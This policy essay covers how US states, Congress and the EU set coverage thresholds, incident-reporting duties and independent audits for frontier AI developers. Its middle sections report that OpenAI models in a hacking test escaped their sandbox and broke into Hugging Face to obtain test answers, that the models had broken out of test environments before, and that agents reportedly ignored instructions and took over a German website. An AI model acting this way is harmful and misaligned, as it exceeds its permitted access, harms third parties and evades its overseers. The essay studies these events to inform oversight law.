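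OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested an easier measure, pretraining loss, as a basis for limits that companies would set themselves. Loss measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, and unlike compute, it reflects improvements in method. Kaplan welcomes the idea but notes that loss ignores reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn much of their skill at coding and science. A legal test based on loss would therefore miss that stage, as a count of pretraining compute does, and the government would need access to the raw model to check the loss.

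A test based only on capability is also circular, because the agency needs access to a model to find out whether it has the right to demand access. A simpler test has to come first, so Heim and Koessler's idea of a filter is still useful despite the evidence against any particular threshold.

### Regulating the company

Revenue is the easiest criterion to check because accountants already audit it, tax authorities already collect the figures, and checking it requires no knowledge of AI. The leading American companies are clearly above the $500 million annual threshold. Anthropic had revenue of $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*, or about 34 times that threshold.

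A revenue threshold alone, though, would not single out AI developers, because many other companies, including supermarket chains, also exceed $500 million. A laboratory could also raise several billion dollars from investors, train a frontier model and use it internally for a year before selling anything. It would escape the state laws' heaviest duties, because those apply only to developers that meet both the compute test and the revenue test. Annual spending on AI research would be a better measure of size, although officials would have to define AI research, and companies would relabel some of it as something else.

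Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, go further and argue that frontier AI statutes should cover large developers rather than particular models or their uses. This would change what the duties apply to, whereas a company-size test only decides who is covered. A covered developer would answer for its security, testing and internal deployment across the whole company, so it would gain nothing by keeping one model at 9 × 10²⁵ operations.

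Kaplan's disclosure greatly strengthens their case. A company that can advance the frontier with a model below the compute threshold probably also has bigger models, unpublished methods and thousands of AI agents working internally, and the risk comes from all of these together. SB 53 already partly takes this approach, since a company with one qualifying model and enough revenue counts as a large frontier developer. But it still uses the compute threshold to define which of the company's models count.

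Entity-based rules still need a threshold, because the legislature must say which companies are large. They also do little about a small team that distils a powerful model cheaply, and a developer might spin off its riskiest work unless the law counts affiliates. A compute threshold therefore remains useful as a second test. A law could cover any developer that either spends above a set amount on AI research or trains a model above 10²⁵ operations, with a light duty to register for those that meet only the compute test. The American laws impose their heaviest duties only on developers that meet both of their tests, so a developer can avoid those duties by falling below either threshold.

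California may widen its coverage. In November 2026 the state recommended baseline standards that all AI companies would have to follow, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). That would leave fewer dangerous developers outside the rules, but the state would have to define "AI company" and oversee every company that fits the definition.

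### Checking a declared figure

Whatever the test, a government will usually learn about a developer from the developer. The sensible first step is to require developers to register when they cross the threshold, and to penalize those that don't. The penalty only works if officials have some chance of catching a false figure, and outsiders have been poor at estimating compute. Willison (2025) records that when Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 3.7 in 2025, the company contacted one commentator to tell him it was not a 10²⁶ model. Nesov had put the initial training of some later Claude models at 3 × 10²⁶ operations. After Kaplan's article, he accepted that several of them were probably below 10²⁶, which would make his estimate for those models at least three times too high.

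Access to company records makes the job much easier, because officials can calculate the same number in two ways. They can use the formula, with the model's design and the size of its training data, or they can work from the hardware. Suppose the developer of the 3.6 × 10²⁵ model says that it ran 10,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Together they do 4 × 10¹⁸ a second, so training should have taken 9 million seconds, or about 104 days. If the electricity bills and job logs show 300 days, the developer would have to explain the difference. An engineer or two could run this check, and it takes far less technical skill than a capability test.

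The logs might be false. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company keep a database of all its computing, including the purpose of every job, and that an independent auditor verify it. They designed the scheme to check how much computing goes to making models more capable, but the same records would show how much went into training a particular model. They concede that the basic version would not withstand a company determined to cheat, and estimate that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. Nobody has tried this at scale. An error of 6% would be good enough for a threshold, since it would matter only for developers close to the threshold.

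Disputes are more likely to be about what counts toward the total. A company might run a hundred small experiments before the main training run, or generate data that it uses for five models. Chips can also work at lower precision, where each operation takes fewer computing resources, but SB 53 counts an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one. Regulators can settle most of these questions by publishing counting rules, and should do so before the first enforcement case.

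A developer that never registers is harder to find, because the state has to look for it in the records of other companies, such as cloud providers and chip sellers. Foreign developers may also refuse to share their records. If a Chinese company publishes a model's weights, officials in Sacramento or Brussels can count the parameters and test the model, but they can't tell from the weights how many tokens went into training. For such a developer, measured capability may be the only one of these tests that a foreign government can apply without the company's help.

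## What do disclosure and incident-reporting laws need in order to work?

The lightest requirement a legislature can place on the developers it covers is to put their safety promises in writing and keep them. California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws that require this and also require developers to report serious incidents to the state. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, and arguably no state law required OpenAI to report it.

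### How a voluntary promise gets legal force

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large developer's safety framework to cover ten subjects, including how the company decides whether a model has a dangerous capability, protects unreleased weights and manages the risks of internal use. The framework is binding because a developer faces a civil penalty for breaking it or misstating its compliance, although the law excuses false statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

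The legislature chose which subjects companies must address but let them decide what to promise, which gives them an incentive to be vague. Suppose one developer promises to test every new model for hacking ability before any employee uses it, while a rival promises "appropriate testing". If both let staff use an untested model for a week, only the first has clearly broken the law, so its lawyers will probably suggest vaguer wording the next year.

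A developer can also change its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company about to exceed one of its own safety limits could raise the limit, continue its work, and explain the change up to 30 days later.

An early dispute was about this kind of wording. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework seemed to require. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the safeguards for models with more autonomy.

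California's law still improves on a voluntary promise, because a company can no longer drop a commitment quietly, and journalists and legislators can challenge its published justification. The wording of New York's law is a little stricter. It requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject, while California requires them only to describe their approach. New York also created an office that can write further rules, which may matter more because officials could use them to require specifics.

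### Three similar state laws

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was originally stricter. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would rewrite it, and the rewrite brought it close to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that Hochul also wanted California's 15-day deadline for incident reports, but legislators insisted on 72 hours. Illinois followed in July 2026 with Senate Bill 315 (SB 315), which uses the same definitions and adds a duty to hire an independent auditor.

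| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 |
| Receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General |
| Normal deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours from a reasonable belief |
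| Who can sue for the main fines | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Whistleblower protection in the act | Yes | None | Yes |

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027, the date given in Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, but under the act the duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor begin a year later. Large developers must file a disclosure statement with the state from January 2027. The requirements to report incidents and new models, and the ban on false statements, have no separate start date, so they also apply from then. The delay makes little difference to the framework, because any company that Illinois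 covers probably has to publish one for California already.

All three laws require every frontier developer to report serious incidents but fine only large developers for failing to do so, a gap that summaries of the laws tend to miss. A laboratory with a model above the compute threshold and $400 million in revenue must therefore report incidents, but faces no fine under these acts if it doesn't. None of the acts lets victims sue over violations either, so only an attorney general can bring a case.

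Whistleblowers matter because the state may otherwise never learn of an incident that a company conceals. California forbids frontier developers from punishing certain employees who tell the Attorney General, a federal authority or a manager that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger, or that it has broken the law. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who raised the concern. If an employee shows that speaking up contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

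These special protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who finds a problem has to rely on general employment law. Illinois has similar rules for the same group, and also amended its general whistleblower law to protect any employee who reports a violation of the act in good faith. New York's amended act has no whistleblower section, which leaves its office more dependent on what companies choose to tell it.

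### Can Washington override the states?

Congress could replace all three laws with a federal one if it overcame its impasse. The president instead issued an executive order in December 2025 that sought to limit state regulation of AI and put states that resisted at risk of losing federal broadband money, according to Government Technology. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, and the threat didn't stop New York from amending its act or Illinois from passing a new one.

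The state laws each let a developer satisfy the reporting duty by meeting a federal standard that the state has recognised as at least as strict. Illinois will recognise a federal standard only if it also requires independent audits, so a federal law that neither required audits nor expressly overrode the states would leave the Illinois duties in place. California's act does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer, so a federal agency that buys AI models could in principle weaken the state's rules through its contracts.

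### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack: GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, and a more powerful model it had not released. The researchers had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests and had confined the models to an environment without internet access. The models got out, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to their test, apparently without being instructed to do so (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*).

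The attack ran from 9 to 13 July, according to the timeline in Forlini (2026), *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. Hugging Face detected the attack, stopped it and reported it to law enforcement. On 16 July it told the public, in *Security incident disclosure* (2026), that an autonomous AI system had gained access to some internal datasets and credentials. Hugging Face did not know whose system it was. Five days later, OpenAI said its own models were behind the breach, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

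OpenAI's delay seems to have been partly because it didn't know about the breach. Paganini (2026) relays a Reuters report that the company noticed it only after the FBI had been alerted and Hugging Face had contained the intrusion. In August, OpenAI published a technical report showing that it had also missed earlier warnings. Its models had been exploiting security flaws and breaking out of test environments for weeks before the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

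### What counts as an incident?

Only California's law was in force in July, but the three states define a "critical safety incident" in identical terms. It means any of the following:

1. Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this causes death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
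4. A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this behaviour, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

Nobody was killed or injured at Hugging Face, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the fourth definition could apply. Arnold and Llerena examine each element of it. The models evaded OpenAI's restrictions, but it is unclear whether they deceived anyone or just used every available means to complete the task. The exception for tests probably doesn't apply, because the test was designed to measure hacking, not to attack a real company. The hardest element to establish is increased catastrophic risk, because stealing test answers is far removed from causing mass casualties. They conclude that a duty to report is doubtful.

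A more basic problem with the definition is that the developer must decide whether a model was deceptive and whether the risk had risen before it has to send a report, but officials need that report to judge either question. The bar for reporting stolen weights is also strangely high. None of the three laws would require a report if a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of the best American model and no one was hurt.

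Arnold and Llerena would widen the definition to cover weight theft and loss of control, even when no one is injured. They would also include events that are unexpected, reveal advanced abilities in areas such as biology and hacking, or expose a security failure. A wider definition would bring in more reports of trivial events, but learning about a model that escaped is worth the hour a developer spends writing a report.

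The European rules cover a broader range of harms. The EU AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report "serious incidents" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the act's rules on general-purpose models. These include serious harm to people or property and serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* points out that it is not entirely clear how severe an incident must be.

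The European reporting duty may also leave out unreleased models, because it begins when a developer places a model on the market. OpenAI said the model mainly responsible for the breach was an internal one it had never released, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small technology firms, argues that the duty applied anyway because GPT-5.6 Sol was available in Europe. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, also considers the breach reportable but warns that future ones may not be. OpenAI would have had a stronger case for not reporting the breach if it had tested only the unreleased model, which was the more dangerous of the two.

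### Who hears about it, and how soon?

Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the breach from a company blog post. American officials were in little better position, since the FBI got its information from the victim.

If the breach was reportable and OpenAI first understood its own role on 21 July, the day it went public, the reporting deadlines would have been quite different. California's 15-day deadline would have fallen on 5 August. The 72-hour deadline in the New York and Illinois laws, had they been in force, would have fallen on 24 July. The AI Act itself requires only that reports be made "without undue delay", but the EU's code of practice, which developers can voluntarily follow to show they comply, sets deadlines of two to 15 days depending on the harm. Its five-day deadline for a serious cybersecurity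 breach would have fallen on 26 July.

New York and Illinois have kept California's 24-hour deadline for reporting emergencies. Under all three laws, the report goes to whichever authority suits the case, such as the police.

But all of these reporting periods start when the developer discovers something. If a model escapes and its developer takes a week to notice, that week doesn't count toward the deadline, so companies with worse monitoring get more time. New York and Illinois reduce the problem by starting the period when the developer reasonably believes an incident has occurred, so a company can't wait for its lawyers to finish an investigation. They could also start it when a reasonably careful developer would have noticed. That rule would have put OpenAI in a much more difficult position after the August report.

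Short deadlines make engineers write the report while they are still trying to contain the damage. Arnold and Llerena suggest a bare notice first and a full account once the event is over. The European system already works roughly this way. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists nine items that a developer must eventually supply, and the first seven belong in the initial report. The last two are an analysis of the root cause and any related patterns, including data on near misses.

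The state laws require much less: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and, in the reporting systems the states must set up, whether it involved internal use. None of the three acts requires the developer to tell the victim. Tom's Hardware, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reports that OpenAI took about ten days to tell Hugging Face that OpenAI's models were responsible. During that time, Hugging Face had to plan for the possibility that the attacker was a criminal or a hostile government and might return.

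### Who investigates, and who learns the result?

California's Office of Emergency Services must review the reports developers send, but the act does not give it power to demand computer logs, interview engineers or visit a laboratory. New York's office can write rules requiring more information after an incident. This is the most useful investigative provision in the three laws, though its effect will depend on how the office uses it.

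Without such powers, officials depend on the company's willingness to explain itself. Arnold and Llerena write that officials would need to know, among other things, how hard the test environment was to escape, what instructions the models had received, whether anything similar had happened before, and when OpenAI planned to resume testing. Outsiders first got much of their detail from the victim, Hugging Face, whose 23-page report Forlini contrasts with the seven bullet points OpenAI had offered by late July.

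The public will learn little from the official reports. All three states exempt them from public-records requests. California may share them with the legislature and the governor, but CalMatters (2025) notes that trade secrets may be removed first. Each state will publish an anonymized annual summary of incidents. California's first is due on 1 January 2027, New York's a year later and Illinois's by January 2029. Because there are so few frontier developers, anyone who follows the industry could identify the company from a reasonably detailed description, and officials will be tempted to leave out the details that make a summary useful.

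Keeping an incident report secret is sometimes justified, since it may describe a software flaw that attackers could exploit. But that risk is also why other developers need to hear about the flaw quickly, and a yearly summary would reach them too late.

Europe is closer than the states to a real investigation. In October 2026 the AI Office sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic over incidents in which their models had hacked other organisations. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) calls this the first test of enforcement. By 6 December the Commission was assessing the replies and could open formal proceedings that month, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Fines can reach 3% of yearly sales. For a company with sales of $50 billion, that is $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times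 California's maximum for a single violation.

The Commission's case is far from certain. Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers disagree about whether the act covers these incidents. The AI Office also gained its enforcement powers only on 2 August, after the breach had ended.

OpenAI's conduct in two other incidents suggests the duty to report is still unsettled in practice. In May, thousands of its agents (models working on tasks with little supervision) allegedly ignored instructions and took over a German website. The Commission received a report on that incident, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). In the other incident, known as RubyGems, a Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that OpenAI was in contact but had filed no formal report. According to PYMNTS, OpenAI says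 the industry has no established standard for disclosing such behaviour, which is a reasonable point, though OpenAI has an obvious interest in making it.

### What aviation does about near misses

Outside researchers found the German website, and Hugging Face detected its own breach. A regulator would rather hear about the smaller failures that precede such incidents, and aviation has a well-tested way of collecting reports of them.

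In December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United crew had made much the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly survived. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then invited pilots to report such errors, but few wanted to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 the FAA gave NASA, which had no power to punish pilots, the job of collecting the reports.

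NASA's staff read each report, call the sender if they need more detail, remove the names and send out warnings. The FAA agrees not to use the reports against the people who file them. A pilot who breaks a rule by accident and reports it within ten days usually avoids a fine or suspension, although the FAA can still record the violation. Accidents, crimes and deliberate violations get no protection. The system now receives more than 100,000 reports a year.

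A similar reporting system for AI might have collected reports of the German takeover in May and the earlier escapes from OpenAI's test environments, and warned other developers that models had begun to break out. But it would have worked only if OpenAI had recognised the signs, which it didn't. A reporting system can only spread what somebody already knows, so companies still need internal monitoring.

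The comparison is weaker in other ways. Removing a developer's name from a report hides very little, because there are far fewer developers than the hundreds of thousands of pilots. Pilots also have a strong reason to want immunity, because a suspension can take away their livelihood. For a company with billions in revenue, immunity from a $1 million fine is little incentive to hand over a document that could end up in a lawsuit or on the front page. Immunity from private lawsuits would be worth more to the company, but it would come at the victims' expense.

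Aviation also has compulsory accident investigations by an independent board, which can examine the wreckage and question the airline. The confidential system supplements those investigations. None of the three state laws creates equivalent investigations for AI. A government that copied only the immunity would give up a penalty without gaining the ability to investigate independently.

Protecting individual engineers may work better. An employee who sees a model get around its restrictions could report it in confidence to a neutral technical body, without having to show that the company had broken the law or endangered the public. Like pilots, engineers risk their careers by speaking up, and there are thousands of engineers, so anonymity is more realistic. The whistleblower provisions in California and Illinois are a start, but they suit reports of serious wrongdoing much better than reports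 of strange results.

### Reading, checking and acting on reports

Reading reports takes fairly little staff time. Suppose a wider definition produced 1,000 short notices a year and each took an official two hours. The total would be 2,000 hours, or little more than one person's working year. Investigation takes much more. If 50 of the notices each needed two engineers for three weeks, the office would need 300 weeks of skilled work, or six or seven full-time engineers. These numbers are invented, but if real workloads are similar, a state could staff a broad duty to send short notices, provided it saves detailed inquiries for the few that seem serious.

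Those engineers are hard to hire. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* describes how hard it is to find people with the right expertise who hold European citizenship and are willing to move to Brussels. Britain's AI Security Institute had about 90 technical staff in August 2025, and a state emergency-management agency in California or Illinois will struggle to match that. New York and Illinois at least have a source of money, since both charge large developers for the cost of running the law, but California's SB 53 has no such charge.

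The states could also share the work. An incident in 2027 might leave three state offices and the AI Office each with reports covering only part of what happened. California, New York and Illinois all allow their officials to pass incident reports to the federal government, which has more expertise in national security. Arnold and Llerena add that the AI Act allows the Commission to share confidential information with other countries under suitable agreements. These laws permit sharing, but officials still have to negotiate the agreements and contact each other.

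Checking a company's account of an incident depends on evidence the company controls. Unless an office can require the company to preserve its logs and hand them over, it can do little more than look for inconsistencies in the account. It also needs ways to learn about incidents that companies don't report, such as tips from employees, complaints from victims and findings from outside researchers. All three states accept incident reports from the public, and Hugging Face's experience suggests that these may sometimes arrive before the company's own.

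The state laws are weakest in the power they give officials to act on a report. Their main sanction is a fine, which an attorney general can win in court long after the event. None of the three acts lets the office that receives incident reports order a developer to disconnect a model or stop an experiment. If the office receives a report that a model has escaped and is still active, the official on duty has to rely on the developer, the police or the governor to stop it.

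## Can independent auditors do the checking?

A state learns from an incident report only after something has gone wrong, and only if the developer noticed. An audit can find a weak safeguard before it fails, and the developer usually pays for the audit. This makes audits attractive to states that employ few engineers. But people use "audit" for three different jobs, some much harder than others.

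- Testing a model for dangerous abilities. The evaluator needs the model itself, preferably with its safety filters off.
- Checking compliance. An auditor compares what the company did with what its safety framework promises. If the framework says that every model gets a hacking test before employees use it, the auditor looks up the date of the test and the date of first use. Someone with an accountant's training and some technical help could do much of this.
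- Judging adequacy. An assessor decides whether the framework would keep the danger acceptably low even if the company followed it perfectly. This takes a view on which dangers are real, how good the tests are and how much risk the public should bear.

A developer with a dangerous model can still pass a compliance audit if the framework is weak, because the audit checks only whether the developer followed the framework. The auditors hired under the White House accord will also face this problem.

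### Illinois and its compliance audit

Illinois is the first American state to make frontier developers hire an auditor. Its SB 315 passed the state House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), and the governor signed it on 6 July 2026. From 1 January 2028, every large developer must have an annual audit of its compliance with its own framework.

The developer chooses the auditor, who must be qualified and have no financial interest in the company. According to a guide by Carahsoft, which sells software to governments, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days and send both to the state's emergency-management agency and the Attorney General. The act also gives the auditor the right to access the company. Auditors can't own shares in the developer, but they still have an interest in being hired again next year.

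New York does not require an audit, although some accounts say it does. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Illinois audit requirement as having "no analog in California or New York law", and Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) agree in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The confusion may come from the safety frameworks. California's law, which New York's amended act closely follows, requires large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risk. A developer that barely uses them can comply by saying so.

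### Two federal proposals

The Great American AI Act, a draft bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan circulated in June 2026, would have created a system of independent verification organisations, which are private bodies that the state authorises to test models or audit developers. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the Commerce Department's testing centre (then CAISI, now CAISSI) would license these verifiers, and every large frontier developer would have to hire one. The verifier would check whether the developer complied with the law and judge whether its framework was adequate.

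Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the audits would take place twice a year. The draft would also have frozen state laws on AI development for three years, and House Democrats opposed it within hours, although Trahan is herself a House Democrat. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that some in the industry also disliked the auditing.

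In July, Obernolte and Trahan followed up with the FRONTIER Act, which separates the two kinds of audit and applies the harder one only to the biggest companies.

| | Illinois SB 315 | Great American AI Act | FRONTIER Act (July version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance audit | Yearly, for large developers | Twice a year, for large developers | Yearly, for large developers |
| Adequacy assessment | None | Ongoing, for large developers | At least every six months, for very large developers |
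| Status | Law, with audits from January 2028 | Draft, replaced by the FRONTIER Act | Introduced in the House |

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) measures size over the previous three years. A frontier developer is "large" if it took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development, and "very large" if it took in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion. This addresses one objection to the state laws, which is that a laboratory that spends heavily but sells little can escape them too easily.

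The bill sets a timetable for the adequacy assessments. The verifier sends its report to the company and to a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, at the same time, so the company can't withhold bad news or negotiate a softer draft. The company then has 14 days to tell the verifier how it will fix any weakness, and the verifier has seven more days to say whether the fix is good enough. Both the plan and the opinion affect what the Under Secretary receives by day 30. If the verifier learns something that undermines an earlier favourable report, it has seven days to write a new one. A developer that breaks these rules faces a fine of up to $1 million for each day of violation.

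The July bill also closes the gap in incident reporting that the Hugging Face breach exposed. Its definition of a critical safety incident includes any theft of weights and any loss of control of a model, even if nobody is hurt. But the bill covers only developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it lets the Under Secretary raise that threshold but not lower it. This power should be the reverse, because training keeps getting more efficient.

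OpenAI backed parts of the bill in September, the first time it had supported a federal requirement for outside assessment, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that the bill would override state safeguards and gives whistleblowers no way to report a violation. If the override covered audits, Illinois's audit requirement could end before the first audit took place. Targeted News Service reported that Trahan released a summary of an updated version on 19 November, with the full text to follow, so the July provisions may change.

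The standard for verifiers is the weakest part of the July text. They must judge whether a developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would bring $200 billion of benefits and a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. A verifier who puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a thousand would calculate an expected loss of $10 billion and pass the company, while one who puts it at one in twenty would calculate a loss of $500 billion and fail it. Competent people disagree about AI risk by at least this much. Congress would be leaving the most disputed question in the field to a private firm hired by the developer, and the answer might depend mostly on which firm the developer chose.

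### Levels of access and assurance

An audit's value also depends on what the auditor could see. With little access, an auditor types questions into the model that the public already uses. With more access, the auditor can test an unreleased model without its filters, read internal test results or interview the engineers. With still more, the auditor can inspect training logs and security systems, and choose which records to examine instead of accepting the ones the company offers.

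Brundage and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four "AI Assurance Levels" to make these differences clear to outsiders. Each level indicates how confident a reader can be in an auditor's conclusion. The lowest covers audits of particular systems over a limited time. The highest requires continuous verification that would hold up even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. They also want auditors to examine the whole organisation, since a model that tests well can still be stored on poorly secured servers.

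Without such a scale, an "independent audit" might mean two weeks with a folder of documents or a year inside the company, and customers and officials couldn't tell which. The scale also shows what a given audit can't rule out. An auditor who saw only what the company selected can conclude only that nothing in the selection contradicted the company's account. A government relying on audits to enforce a treaty, or to decide whether a very dangerous model could stay in use, would need something close to the highest level. Nobody has yet shown that an auditor can reach that level at a frontier developer.

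The FRONTIER Act's access rules are more generous than current practice. A verifier could see unredacted records, question staff and examine systems as far as the assessment reasonably required. The company could impose only narrow security rules, and the verifier would have to describe any serious limit in its report. The yearly compliance auditor's access would have weaker protection. The company could make that auditor read documents on its premises and restrict note-taking, which would protect trade secrets but make it harder to support a finding later.

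### METR at Anthropic

The fullest recent example of outside scrutiny is voluntary. In November 2026, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which examined whether Anthropic's own models were speeding up the company's research. This matters because very fast progress could outpace safety work at Anthropic and elsewhere.

Anthropic gave METR access to internal data, and METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It judged that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. In a separate review, METR found that the risk report Anthropic published in August had understated the speed-up.

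Five days after the assessment, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its own safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It attributed this to what it expected of future models rather than what it had observed. The timing suggests that METR's work may have had some influence, but Anthropic might have reached the same conclusion without it.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from the published assessment, saying it could help other developers speed up. That reason is plausible, and a regulator might have accepted it. But readers have to trust METR on the central finding, and the company under examination decided what they could read. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary and the Attorney General see an unredacted assessment on request, so at least two people outside the company and its verifier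 could check whether the evidence supports the conclusion.

For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR read both redacted and unredacted drafts of the report. It warned afterwards that its methods would not have held up against a developer who tried to game them. In May 2026, METR concluded that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a survey of how its staff used the models. METR criticised the survey's sample size and the framing of its questions, and said that people's estimates of how much AI helps them are generally unreliable. METR did not examine whether Anthropic was right to keep other evidence private, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

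These reviews are good evidence that outsiders can understand a frontier developer's internal evidence and publicly disagree with the company. They are much weaker evidence about how a compulsory system would work, because Anthropic invited the scrutiny and could have ended it. A developer with more to hide would not have asked for a review, and under Illinois's law it could look for an auditor with lower standards.

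### What happens when the company picks its auditor

The best evidence on that danger comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Each plant chose and paid its auditor, who sent the readings to the state's pollution regulator. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment, conducted with the regulator, that tested whether a different arrangement would produce honest readings.

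They took 473 plants in two regions. By lot, 233 moved to a new system and the other 240 carried on as before. The new system changed several things at once:

1. Plants no longer picked their auditors, who were allocated at random.
2. A central pool paid every auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover the cost of proper measurement.
3. Engineers from independent colleges went back to the same plants, without warning the auditors which ones, and repeated about a fifth of the readings.
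4. In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the repeat measurements earned more.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine particles that damage the lungs), but the true figure was 59%, according to the research summary by Duflo and colleagues. The auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limit, which is unlikely to happen by chance. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a reading that actually broke the standard.

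The plants then cut their average emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, where a standard deviation measures how widely emissions vary from plant to plant. The drop was modest overall, but it came mostly from the heaviest polluters. They had the most to fear once the regulator knew their true emissions, because it could shut a plant down.

The experiment can't show which change had the most effect, since every plant in the new system got all of them. It also doesn't show that company-paid auditors always lie. But Illinois and both federal proposals let the developer choose and pay the auditor, as Gujarat let plants do before the reform. The FRONTIER Act forbids developers to make the compliance auditor's fee depend on the findings. Such a ban would not have fixed the old Gujarat system, because an auditor who reported the truth could still lose the customer.

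### A market with a handful of customers

Central payment would transfer easily to frontier AI. Illinois already charges large developers for the cost of administering its law, and a state could collect the audit fee the same way and pass it to the auditor. Because there are so few developers, one official could run the scheme.

Having the state assign auditors would also do more good in AI than in Gujarat, because each client matters more to an AI auditor. Suppose four firms audit eight developers, two each. A firm that offends one client loses half its income, while an auditor with fifty factories as clients could afford to lose one. State assignment would end this dependence even if there were only three or four auditors.

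Randomly assigning auditors creates problems at AI developers that it doesn't create at factories, though. A new team might need months to understand a developer's systems, and each additional team adds people who could leak the model weights. Assigning each team for a fixed term of perhaps three years, then requiring a change, would preserve most of the benefit. The state would also have to exclude many candidates from particular audits, because people who understand frontier models have often worked for the companies that build them, or hope to.

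The repeat measurements are harder to copy for AI. In Gujarat, an engineer could put a probe into the same chimney and compare the reading with the auditor's. A second team can also repeat a test on an AI model, if the developer has kept that exact version, and can re-check a compliance audit against the company's logs. But an adequacy assessment is an opinion, so a second team's disagreement could mean that the first was lenient or just that the question is hard. The researchers in Gujarat also had enough readings to see them cluster suspiciously just below the limit, and a dozen AI audits a year would be too few to reveal such a pattern.

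Honest reports reduced pollution because the regulator could impose serious penalties. An accurate audit of an AI developer might change very little if it leads only to a $1 million fine. The July bill doesn't itself require a developer to fix every weakness a verifier finds, although the Under Secretary must write rules on when fixes are required.

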